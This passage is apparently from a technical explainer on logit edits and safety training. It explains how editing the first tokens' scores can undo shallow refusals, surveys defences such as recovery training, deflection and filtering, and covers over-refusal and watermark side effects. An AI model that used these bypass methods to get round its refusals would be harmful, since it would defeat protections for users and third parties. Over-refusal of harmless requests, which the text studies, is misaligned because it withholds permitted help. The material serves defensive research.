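| Question to the user | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 | 0.166 |

If the edit cancels half the shift, refusal is still four times as likely as either alternative. Under greedy decoding, the model would refuse every time until the edit cancelled about 72% of the shift.

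For a whole answer, the shifts add up:

ln [P_trained(answer) / P_base(answer)] = the sum of the shifts of its tokens

Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a 200-token harmful answer by 20, which makes the answer about 485 million times less likely. The whole reduction could fall on the first four tokens, or it could be spread evenly, at 0.1 per token. Ordinary testing samples answers from the beginning, so the answer would be equally rare in both cases. Cancelling the shift at the first four positions would restore the answer's original probability if the whole reduction were there. If the reduction were spread evenly, the answer would still be about 325 million times less likely than in the base model.

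### The argument in four steps

The case that a small edit can bypass a refusal runs as follows:

1. The first few tokens of an answer largely settle whether the model refuses.
2. Training changed the scores of those tokens by a finite amount.
3. Later tokens mostly follow the opening, whatever it is.
4. An edit to a few scores can therefore undo much of the safety training.

In published tests, changes to decoding raised the rate of harmful compliance in open-weight chat models. The conclusion is therefore true of some models, but each step of the argument holds only to some degree, and developers can train models in ways that weaken it.

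### Where trained and base models differ

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared chat models with the base models they came from. They had the chat model answer 1,000 varied requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, the two models agreed on the breed's name, weight and length. They disagreed mostly on words that open or organize an answer, and on words of apology, warning and refusal. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on.

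In this comparison, the base model always read text that the chat model had written. Its agreement late in an answer therefore shows that it continues in the style of the opening it receives, which supports the claim that later tokens follow the first ones. The base model might not have written the same answer by itself.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the trained and base models at each position in those answers. For both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. They call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

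The trained models also usually opened their refusals with the same words. Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to the 330 instructions with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% with a single phrase. To find out how much of the safety came from these openings, the researchers placed a short refusal at the start of the base models' answers and let the models continue.

| Base model | Harmful answers, no opening supplied | Harmful answers after a refusal opening |
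|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1% |

The ranges cover five different openings. In models without safety training, an opening of a few words reproduced most of the measured effect of that training, but safety-trained models gave no harmful answers after the same openings.

Qi and colleagues also tested the importance of the first tokens by protecting them during fine-tuning. Training the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. They then repeated the training with a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and only weakly restrained the rest. This time the rate rose to 4.6%. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements because it shows that protecting the opening preserves most of the refusals.

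Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, asked how much of the training they could reproduce at the output alone. A model's last layer multiplies a vector h, which summarizes the prefix, by a matrix W to produce the logits. Chen and colleagues left the rest of the Llama 2 base model unchanged and trained an addition to this matrix, ΔW, to imitate the chat model:

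new logits = W·h + ΔW·h

The second term is a logit edit that the software can compute from information already inside the base model.

| Test, Llama 2 7B | Base model | Base model with ΔW | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The edit reproduced the entire measured safety effect, in this model and in the 13B version, but only about half of the improvement in mathematics. In one printed example, the edited model worked through a shopping problem in the chat model's step-by-step style but added three prices incorrectly.

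The base model's summary of the prefix must therefore already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well enough for the last layer to use the difference. The test used direct requests, so it doesn't show that the added refusals would survive attempts to get around them. Chen and colleagues also attached the trained addition to a model whose safety training had been undone by fine-tuning, and it recovered 88% of the lost effect.

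### How large the shift is

Unlike a mask, training leaves every logit finite, so it can make a compliant opening extremely unlikely but not impossible. The KL penalty that developers often use in preference training also limits how far training moves the scores.

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, took the highest logit of any refusing token at the first position and subtracted the highest logit of any token that would begin a willing answer. In the October 2026 version of the paper, they report that training widened this gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of toxic prompts across three model families. They conclude that the resulting margin can still be thin.

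A gap of 3 logits makes the top refusal token about 20 times as likely as the top compliance token, and a gap of 10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely. Under greedy decoding, the model can refuse every time with either gap, so a perfect refusal rate in ordinary tests is little evidence of how large the gap is.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

The two usual training stages give a model little practice at refusing partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes the text that would follow one.

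Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training adjusts the scores. When a model learns to imitate a response, training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At the start of a refusal, the base model might give the right token a probability of 0.02, so the push is 0.98. Once the refusal is under way, the base model can predict much of the rest, and a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1.

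They tested this with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. For both kinds of response, the average probability of the next token in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5, so the base models would readily continue either one.

Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that the probability of each later token approaches 1, in which case later positions would contribute almost nothing to training. The measured probability is 0.5, which gives a training signal half its maximum strength. Training on later tokens is therefore weaker than on the first ones but still substantial.

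*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a second explanation. Early tokens affect the prediction of every later token, so the parts of the network that process them receive training signals from many positions, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. Since this applies to language-model training in general, it cannot explain why some safety methods affect much later parts of an answer than others do.

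Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found such a difference between two ways of using the same data. They trained three models whose built-in refusals had been removed, using direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. One method used the pairs in random order. The other moved from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, using the model trained in each stage as the reference for the next.

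The researchers measured depth by calculating how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with random order and 9.0 with the staged method. The staged method also made models less likely to continue harmful answers that had been started for them.

| Model | Random order | Staged training |
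|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Even the smaller reduction makes each token of a recorded unsafe response about 27 times less likely on average, yet the models trained in random order still continued a third or more of the harmful openings. One likely reason is that a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. Training can make one wording very improbable but leave another with the same content quite probable, so a large shift on particular tokens protects less than it appears to.

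### Training a model to recover

The most direct response to the argument is to teach models to refuse even after they have started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples of refusals. Half began with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to the refusal, and the rest began with the refusal as usual. The training data also included ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it helpful.

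| Test | Harmful answers, original model | Harmful answers after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Altered sampling settings, first set of requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Altered sampling settings, second set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The training also made the model's scores diverge more from the base model's at later positions, as intended. On ordinary instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The claim that later tokens follow the opening is mostly false for this model's first 40 tokens.

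The protection weakens in longer answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with this kind of training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. Ordinary chat models almost never refused at that point. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which the paper describes as deeply aligned, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens.

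These refusal rates come from searching the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases. The search would miss cases where the model stopped being harmful without using one of these phrases, so the rates probably understate the protection somewhat. But the decline with length is too steep to be explained entirely by these missed cases.

Lyu and colleagues argue that training for greater depth is the wrong goal, because an answer can turn harmful at any point, even after a long, proper refusal. They propose training the model to recover from the most dangerous of several randomly placed departures. Their first version improved on ordinary training, but they present it only as a starting point.

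### Answering a harmless question instead

Recovery training still relies on refusing, and an edit that continues throughout the answer can work against the later refusal just as it did against the first. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to appear to cooperate when something blocks the refusal, but to answer a harmless question on the same subject instead.

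GPT-4o turned each of 100 harmful instructions into a harmless question about the same topic. For example, a request for ways to steal from a museum became a question about how museums protect their collections. Each training pair contained a harmful answer to the original request and a useful answer to the harmless question. Both answers opened with the same cooperative wording, so the model could learn the difference only from what came later.

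The researchers then tested the models on 520 harmful requests while editing the logits to make refusal less likely. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Original | Recovery training | Strategic deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 89.3% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 94.7% | not tested | 13.1% |

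Without the edits, the deflection-trained models still usually refused openly, though the Llama 3.2 model's rate of open refusal fell from 95.8% to 85.6%. Scores on short tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics hardly changed. The Llama 3.2 model gave harmful answers 72.6% of the time after ordinary direct preference optimization on the same pairs, compared with 8.5% after the variant that Rachidy and colleagues chose, which also trains the model to imitate the safe answers.

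Deflection works better than recovery here because it doesn't depend on particular words. A safe answer about museum security shares much of its vocabulary with a harmful one, so an edit that penalises refusal wording has little effect on it. Bans on single words fail for the same reason, but in this case the limitation helps safety.

The edits in this experiment were designed to prevent refusals, however, so the results don't show how well deflection would work against an edit designed to prevent it. The sample answers from both the original and the retrained models contain many misspellings and broken words. Heavy editing damages the text, so an answer that a judge counts as harmful may still have little practical use.

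### Deciding before the answer begins

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, where it can consider whether a request is harmful. The trace may therefore contain a long argument for refusing before the answer begins. The model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier text would then favour refusal, and an edit to the first few tokens of the answer would have to overcome the effect of that argument.

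*ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, and then its reply. The divergence from the model without this training was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and gradually disappeared during the reply. Replacing the decision still made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the replacement, although training had also made the reply itself more resistant. The design removes the weak point at the start of the answer but creates a new one at the decision, where a small change has a large effect.

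In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called RECAP to train models to resist flawed reasoning. In half of the safety examples, the trace began with unsafe reasoning from another model, and the model earned a high reward only if it still reached a safe answer. They did the opposite for harmless requests, starting the trace with reasoning that argued for refusing. They compared RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data.

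They then replaced the entire reasoning trace with unsafe reasoning, so that the models had to answer immediately. The two models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, gave safe answers 98% and 96% of the time after RECAP, compared with 70% and 73% after ordinary training. RECAP replaces only some of the traces during training. When all the safety examples began with flawed reasoning, the models became less safe because they never learned to start reasoning safely by themselves.

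This is the best result among the defences that change how a model responds, but it concerns the text the model reads. The experiments did not edit the answer's logits, so they don't show how well the same models would resist logit edits at every token of the answer.

### Knowledge the model never acquired

All these defences train the model to respond differently but leave the harmful knowledge in it. To try to keep the knowledge out, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data and trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The stronger filter searched for a list of technical terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The weaker filter worked the same way in that stage, but in the final stage it used a classifier to keep harmless documents that contained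 the terms.

The filtered models scored much lower on the targeted topics, and no better than chance on one form of the test. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering defeats the four-step argument differently from the other methods. If the base model doesn't know a fact, cancelling the trained shift won't recover it. A logit edit could still raise the scores of the right tokens, but its designer would already have to know which tokens those were.

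The protection has two limits. First, the filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a different method, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked this use. However, none of the defences they tested, alone or combined, withstood an attack that used both further training and information in the prompt. Second, filtering works only against harms that depend on specialized knowledge. A model can write an insult or a threatening letter without rare facts, and a developer could not remove the language it needs without ruining the model.

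### Someone who controls every step

A person who controls every step of decoding can choose every token and, in the extreme case, write the whole text without the model. Defences can't prevent harmful text from appearing under these conditions, but they can change how much the model contributes and how much the person needs to know already.

A shallow refusal offers little protection by this standard, since bypassing it takes no knowledge of the subject. Recovery training means the person has to keep editing for longer. Deflection is harder to bypass, because the person has to distinguish, word by word, a harmful answer from a harmless one on the same topic. Someone without the expertise to do this would need a second model to do it for them.

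A difference method could override refusals by comparing the trained model with its base version. Refusal, recovery and deflection are all shifts from the base model, and the method can compute and cancel them at every step. But cancelling them completely only gives back the base model, which the person must already have to make the comparison. It also cancels the model's instruction-following training, so the answers may become less useful as well as less safe. A trained model whose base version is unavailable is harder to edit this way, although further training may still remove its refusals if the person has its weights.

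Of these defences, only filtering still limits someone who fully controls the scores, because no change to the scores can supply a missing fact. If the person adds the fact to the prompt, the model may still help them understand or apply it, but it contributes less because they have already found the most important part.

Logit edits also leave the network's internal activations untouched, and Zhang and colleagues found that these can still be used to detect a harmful answer, even while the model is writing it. Their method briefly inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn, then reads the activations at that point with a simple classifier. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on validation data for models from several families. The method stopped nearly all harmful answers in tests with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text already in place. An operator can run this check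 beside the decoding software to protect a hosted service from its users, but a person who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

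## Small shifts between caution and helpfulness: safeguards, over-refusal and watermarks

Most operators who edit a safety-trained model's scores want to make it refuse more reliably, stop it from refusing harmless questions, or mark its text so that they can recognize it later. All three kinds of edit can change how often the model refuses, though none is meant to defeat its refusals.

A model can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program, because "kill" also appears in many harmful requests. An edit that raises the scores of refusal tokens equally on every prompt reduces harmful answers but increases over-refusal. To reduce one without increasing the other, the edit has to depend on the request.

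### Strengthening the first two tokens

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around safety training. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed in *SafeDecoding* that when a jailbreak succeeds, tokens that commonly begin a refusal often remain among the most probable. In their example, "Sure" is far ahead, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" are still near the top.

To raise such tokens, they first made a more cautious copy of the model. They gave the original 36 harmful requests, used GPT-4 to pick out the responses that refused, and fine-tuned the copy on those. An answer then begins as follows:

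1. Both models compute probabilities for the next token.
2. The software takes the k most probable tokens from each model, increases k until the two lists share at least five tokens, and discards all the others.
3. It gives each shared token the score p_original + 3 × (p_cautious − p_original).
4. It picks the token with the highest score.

After two tokens, the original model continues alone. Like the expert and anti-expert method, this method exaggerates the difference between two models, but it uses probabilities instead of logits. A multiplier of 1 would reproduce the cautious copy's probabilities, so a multiplier of 3 goes well past them. The numbers below are invented.

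| Prompt | Token | Original | Cautious copy | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Jailbreak | "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking | "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

A probability can't be negative, but greedy decoding uses only the ranking. The edit blocks the jailbreak as intended. It also causes a refusal of the harmless question, even though both models gave answering a higher probability than refusing.

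Xu and colleagues tested six kinds of jailbreak. On Vicuna 7B, an early chat model with weak safety training, success rates fell from 40–100% to 0–9%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the highest rate fell from 32% to 4%. Generation took 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2, and scores on a general instruction-following test fell by 1% and 5% respectively.

They counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. This misses responses that refuse and then comply anyway, which they found in 31 of 250 cases. But on the Vicuna jailbreaks, GPT-4's harm ratings also fell, from between 3.6 and 4.9 out of 5 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so most of the improvement appears to be real.

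The general test covered ordinary tasks such as writing and coding, where few requests look suspicious. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) also tested SafeDecoding on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless questions resembling harmful ones. On Llama 2, SafeDecoding raised the refusal rate on those questions from 17.8% to 80.3%. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only 1.2 points, so an operator who checked only task accuracy would have missed the rise in refusals.

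### An edit that vanishes when two models agree

Banerjee and colleagues' own method combines an activation edit with a logit edit. For the activation edit, they wrote about 100 prompts, each pairing ten harmful questions with safe answers. They ran these through the model and averaged the outputs of its most influential attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. They summed the averages into one vector and added half of it to the activations at the ninth layer.

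For the logit edit, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. At every step, the software takes the larger of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to one. Calling this combined distribution C, the new score is

p − 0.99 × C

If the two models agree, C equals p, so every token keeps 1% of its probability and rescaling restores the original distribution. If instead the main model gives "Sure" 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the harmful copy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the larger values for each token are 0.9 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31. The new scores are −0.09 for "Sure" and 0.10 for "Sorry", so the model refuses. The harmful copy should differ from the main model mostly on harmful requests, so ordinary answers should barely change.

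| Test | Llama 2 7B | With SafeDecoding | With SafeInfer | Mistral 7B | With SafeInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 20.0% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 21.5% |
| Harmful answers, TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest questions | 17.8% | 80.3% | 20.1% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Broad knowledge | 46.9% | 45.7% | 46.5% | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 22.3% | 22.0% | 22.1% | 51.9% | 51.5% |

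The logit edit accounts for most of the reduction in harmful answers. On Llama 2, it alone reduced harmful answers on AdvBench to 1.9%, while the activation edit alone reduced them only to 14.6%. Mistral still gave harmful answers to nearly half the TechHazardQA requests, so low over-refusal doesn't mean a safeguard is sufficient.

The method runs a second model at every step, although speculative sampling can reduce the number of runs. The operator also has to store a model trained to give harmful answers, which is a risk if anyone steals it.

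### Checking the request first

Another approach changes decoding only when a request looks harmful. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) checks for harmful requests using gradients, which measure how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect the probability of a given answer.

They prepared ten safe and ten unsafe prompts and computed gradients for the answers "Sure" and "Sorry". They kept only the parts of the network where the gradients for unsafe prompts resembled one another much more than they resembled those for safe prompts. For each new request, the software computes the gradients for both answers and compares them with those of the unsafe prompts. It flags the request only if both similarity scores exceed their thresholds.

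For a flagged request, the software prefills the answer with a short opening such as "Sorry, I can't". This works at any temperature, but it guarantees only those tokens, and the model could still comply later in the answer.

An earlier detector, GradSafe, used only "Sure". The table compares the two detectors with SafeDecoding. Chiniya and colleagues give false alarms as a share of all test prompts, including harmful ones. The table gives them as a share of the harmless prompts, calculated from the paper's other results. For SafeDecoding, a false alarm is a refusal of a harmless prompt.

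| Method | XSTest: harmful caught | XSTest: harmless flagged | ToxicChat: harmful caught | ToxicChat: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 95.0% | 12.8% | 66.4% | 1.7% |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 91.0% | 6.0% | 72.7% | 2.7% |
| SafeDecoding | 100% | 81.2% | 92.6% | 67.8% |

Adding "Sorry" halved the false alarms on XSTest but let more harmful requests through. On ToxicChat, which contains real user conversations, it caught more harmful requests but raised more false alarms. The new detector is therefore not clearly better overall than the old one. SafeDecoding's 81% on XSTest is close to the 80% that Banerjee and colleagues found, so its over-refusal is probably not specific to one test.

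The figures for the two detectors describe only the detectors, not the complete system. Any request that a detector lets through goes to the ordinary model, which may still refuse it, whether the request is harmful or harmless.

Even with a low false-alarm rate, most flagged requests can be harmless. Suppose 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful. At its ToxicChat rates, Gradient-Controlled Decoding would catch 727 of the 1,000 harmful requests and flag about 2,700 harmless ones, so nearly four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

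The first token took 80 to 101 milliseconds without the check. The check added 13 to 18 milliseconds to that and did not delay later tokens. It requires access to the weights and extra memory for the gradients. Chiniya and colleagues tested only single requests, so the check's performance in longer conversations is unknown.

### Subtracting a general tilt towards refusal

Safety training can itself cause over-refusal. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, to be helpful and then to be safe. When the safety training was strong, the model sometimes refused harmless requests, often starting with "I'm sorry" or "Unfortunately". They suspected that some of the change safety training made to the model's next-token scores was unrelated to the request.

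To isolate that part, they built 500 prompts from random tokens, each followed by a random partial answer. These strings mean nothing, so there is no reason to refuse them. For each of the first 20 positions in an answer, they calculated

bias(position, token) = average of (logit after safety training − logit before)

The logits of tokens such as "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "cannot" and "No" had risen far more than those of most other tokens, even when the preceding text was nonsense. The shift was larger when a weaker KL penalty let training move the model further. Tran and colleagues also retrained the model without nearly 2,000 examples whose responses began with negative words. The shift was similar, so copying these openings can't be the whole cause.

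As a remedy, they subtract the estimated bias from the safety-trained model's logits during generation. For each token in the vocabulary, the bias depends only on the position in the response, and the subtraction stops after 20 tokens. The operator needs the earlier model to estimate the bias but not to generate answers.

Suppose safety training raised the logit of "Sorry" by 3 on random nonsense prompts, by 3 on a question about a recipe, and by 8 on a request for help with fraud. Subtracting the 3 measured on nonsense cancels the increase for the recipe but leaves 5 for the fraud. The method works if training raised the logits of refusal tokens more on harmful requests than on nonsense. Tran and colleagues warn that it would fail if the prompts used to estimate the bias overlapped too much with the topics of the safety training, because it would subtract the intended caution too.

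For one of their models, the subtraction increased how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original Alpaca model's, from 59% to 67%. They tested safety on 4,488 harmful prompts, using an automatic classifier to judge whether the answers were safe, and reported that safety stayed high. The table compares the resulting model with two others that started from the same Alpaca model.

| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Safe answers, adult content | Safe answers, security threats |
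|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO | 68.2% | 55.9% | 88.2% |
| Safe RLHF, version 2 | 40.3% | 77.9% | 97.4% |
| Debiased model | 67.1% | 76.5% | 97.4% |

The debiased model was nearly as helpful as the first and nearly as safe as the second. These comparisons also reflect differences in training. To measure the effect of the subtraction itself, Tran and colleagues combined safety and helpfulness into one score for the whole set of models they trained. For adult content, that score rose from 0.846 to 0.931. A combined score can improve even if safety falls slightly, so an operator would also want to see the safety and helpfulness results separately.

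The subtraction also reduces how far refusal tokens outscore other tokens on harmful prompts. This could make the model easier to jailbreak, even if tests with direct requests show no loss of safety.

Removing a refusing opening did not always produce a useful answer either. Some answers contained none of the usual refusal phrases but were still unhelpful, and the share of answers without those phrases improved more than the win rate.

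### A watermark made of random biases

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with the right key recognize a model's text. The person who adds one usually wants the model to behave exactly as before. At each step, the green-list method uses the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary pseudorandomly into green and red tokens, then adds a fixed number δ to the logits of the green tokens.

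A detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, without running the model. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and the text has T tokens, ordinary text should contain about γT of them. The detector computes

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 0.25, 200 tokens of text generated without the watermark would contain 50 green tokens on average. If the text contains 90, z is 6.5, which would be extremely unlikely by chance.

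The lists don't depend on meaning, but they can still change how often a model refuses. Suppose its reply to a harmful request can begin only with a refusing token, at 90%, or an answering token, at 10%, and δ is 2. If only the refusing token is green, its probability rises to 98.5%. If only the answering token is green, the probability of refusal falls to 55%. Each case happens 18.75% of the time, and otherwise both tokens have the same colour and their probabilities don't change. On average, the refusal rate falls to 85%, so harmful answers rise from 10% to 15%.

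By the same calculation, a model that would refuse a harmless question 10% of the time refuses it 15% of the time with the watermark. Random biases weaken strong preferences, whether for refusing or for answering, so they can increase both harmful answers and over-refusal.

### Watermarks that preserve probabilities on average

In September 2026, the vLLM server gained a watermark that avoids this weakening. The server can draw a token by adding a random number to each logit and picking the largest total. The watermark computes these numbers from a secret key, the candidate token and, by default, the last four tokens (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026, *Watermarking in vLLM*). A detector with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether they were unusually high for the chosen tokens.

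The guarantee is that, averaged over all possible keys, each text has the same probability as under ordinary sampling. If a model would refuse a prompt 90% of the time, 90% of keys lead to a refusal. But with one fixed key and no other source of randomness, the same prompt always gets the same answer, so a user who gets a harmful answer will get it again on every retry.

The guarantee also doesn't make different prompts independent under one key. The tokens just before an answer are often the same markers in every conversation. If the watermark's random numbers depend only on those markers, they are the same for every answer's first token. Suppose the model can open only by refusing or answering, and the key gives refusing an advantage of 2. The model will then refuse every prompt where the probability of refusing was above 12%. About one key in eight gives refusing at least that large an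 advantage, and another one in eight favours answering as strongly. These effects cancel out across keys, but an operator who uses one key may get a consistently stricter or looser model.

Rialland and colleagues compared Qwen3.5 27B with and without the watermark on mathematics, programming and instruction following. The scores differed by at most 2 points, with overlapping error bars. None of these tests measures refusals of harmful or suspicious-looking requests.

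### What watermarks did to refusals

*Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested both kinds of watermark with 3,819 harmful prompts and 680 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests. The paper calls the second kind of watermark, the type vLLM uses, a Gumbel watermark.

| Model | Change in over-refusal, green list | Change in over-refusal, Gumbel | Harmful answers |
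|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +14.2% | +43.5% | Fewer |
| Qwen2 7B | −7.0% | −9.1% | +1.2% with green list, +3.9% with Gumbel |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | Almost none | Almost none | More |

Phi-3-Mini gave fewer harmful answers because it refused more requests of every kind, without getting better at recognizing harm. Qwen2 refused less and gave more harmful answers. When a user asked Llama 3.1 how to get a credit card in a dog's name, the unwatermarked model replied that this was highly unlikely and pointed to the law, while the watermarked model began listing the steps.

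The watermarks also affected larger models. Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 27B gave more harmful answers under both watermarks, while Qwen2.5 14B became more cautious under the green list. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the green list affected safety less as the models got larger, while the Gumbel watermark affected it more. Answers to factual questions generally became less truthful, especially under the green list, though Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 27B stayed close to their original scores.

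Verma and colleagues suggest that the green list's effect depends on which safety-related tokens happen to be green. Because the lists keep changing, the effect should even out over a long text, but it may not at the first token if every answer follows the same markers. For the Gumbel watermark, they argue that limiting the randomness changes the path each text takes. The shared random numbers at the first token could also explain the large change in Phi-3-Mini. Repeating the test with several keys would show how much of the effect comes from the key.

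The main tests used a temperature of 1.0. Verma and colleagues found noticeable effects at temperatures above 0.6, a range that includes the value of about 0.7 that many services use. Stronger watermarks were easier to detect but lowered the scores that a reward model gave the answers.

A medical test also found that the effect depends on the model. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a strong green-list watermark (δ = 5) raised the share of answers flagged as potentially harmful by 12.8 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B, but changed it by no more than 2 points on three larger models. Ratings of diagnostic accuracy barely changed, but medical terms became less precise.

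### Choosing among watermarked answers

Verma and colleagues' remedy is best-of-n sampling, with a reward model choosing among two to four watermarked answers. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, choosing the best of n raises the average by at least

σ × √(ln n) / √(π ln 2)

This is 0.56σ for two answers and 0.80σ for four. Two answers are therefore enough to offset a watermark that lowers the average score by up to 0.56σ.

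In the experiments, having the reward model choose among four watermarked answers restored truthfulness to roughly the original level or better, reduced harmful answers and generally reduced over-refusal. Choosing the most fluent answer instead gave no improvement with the green list, since a harmful answer can be fluent. The baseline was a single unwatermarked answer, and unwatermarked results would also have improved if the reward model had chosen among several. The remedy therefore compensates for the damage without removing its cause.

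Having the software choose between two answers hardly changed detection. With the green list on Llama 3.1 8B, the detector missed 6.4% of watermarked texts, compared with 6.5% before. In both cases it wrongly flagged 5.9% of unwatermarked texts, far too many to support an accusation of cheating. Generating two answers doubles the computation, and the reward model adds more.

The standard Gumbel watermark gives identical answers to the same prompt, so a reward model has no alternatives to compare. Verma and colleagues added a second random draw to make the answers vary, but with this change the watermark no longer preserves the model's token probabilities on average. With two possible tokens, a probability of 0.9 becomes about 0.82. If the more likely token starts a refusal and the other starts a harmful answer, the chance of a harmful answer nearly doubles, from 0.1 to about 0.18, before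 the reward model is applied. *SOLO* (2026) proposes a watermark intended to preserve the model's probabilities under repeated sampling.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Anyone deploying one of these edits needs to compare the model with and without it on harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, factual questions and the tasks users will give it, because a good result on one doesn't ensure a good result on another. For example, SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 0.298 to 0.376, but the same model refused four-fifths of the harmless XSTest questions.

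The edited and unedited models need to be tested with the same prompts and the same judge. Xu and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and found that unedited Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of the direct requests from AdvBench. Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether an answer raised ethical concerns, and reported a compliance rate of 20% for the same model. Different prompts or settings may also explain some of the gap, so the figures can't serve as a before-and-after comparison. The judge has to read complete answers too, because an answer may start with a refusal and then help, or contain no refusal phrases and still be useless.

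Detecting a small change takes many test prompts. A deployer needs about 3,800 separate prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 2% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. XSTest has only 250 harmless questions, which is enough to detect SafeDecoding's over-refusal but not a change of one or two percentage points. For a watermark, the deployer should repeat the tests with the key and temperature the service will use, and again after changing either one.

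## Editing the words a model reasons with

A reasoning trace is often thousands of tokens long, and the model bases its answer on it. An edit that changes the trace's wording therefore also changes what the model reasons from. If the edit makes the model skip or repeat a check, it can change a calculation, a decision to refuse or the final answer.

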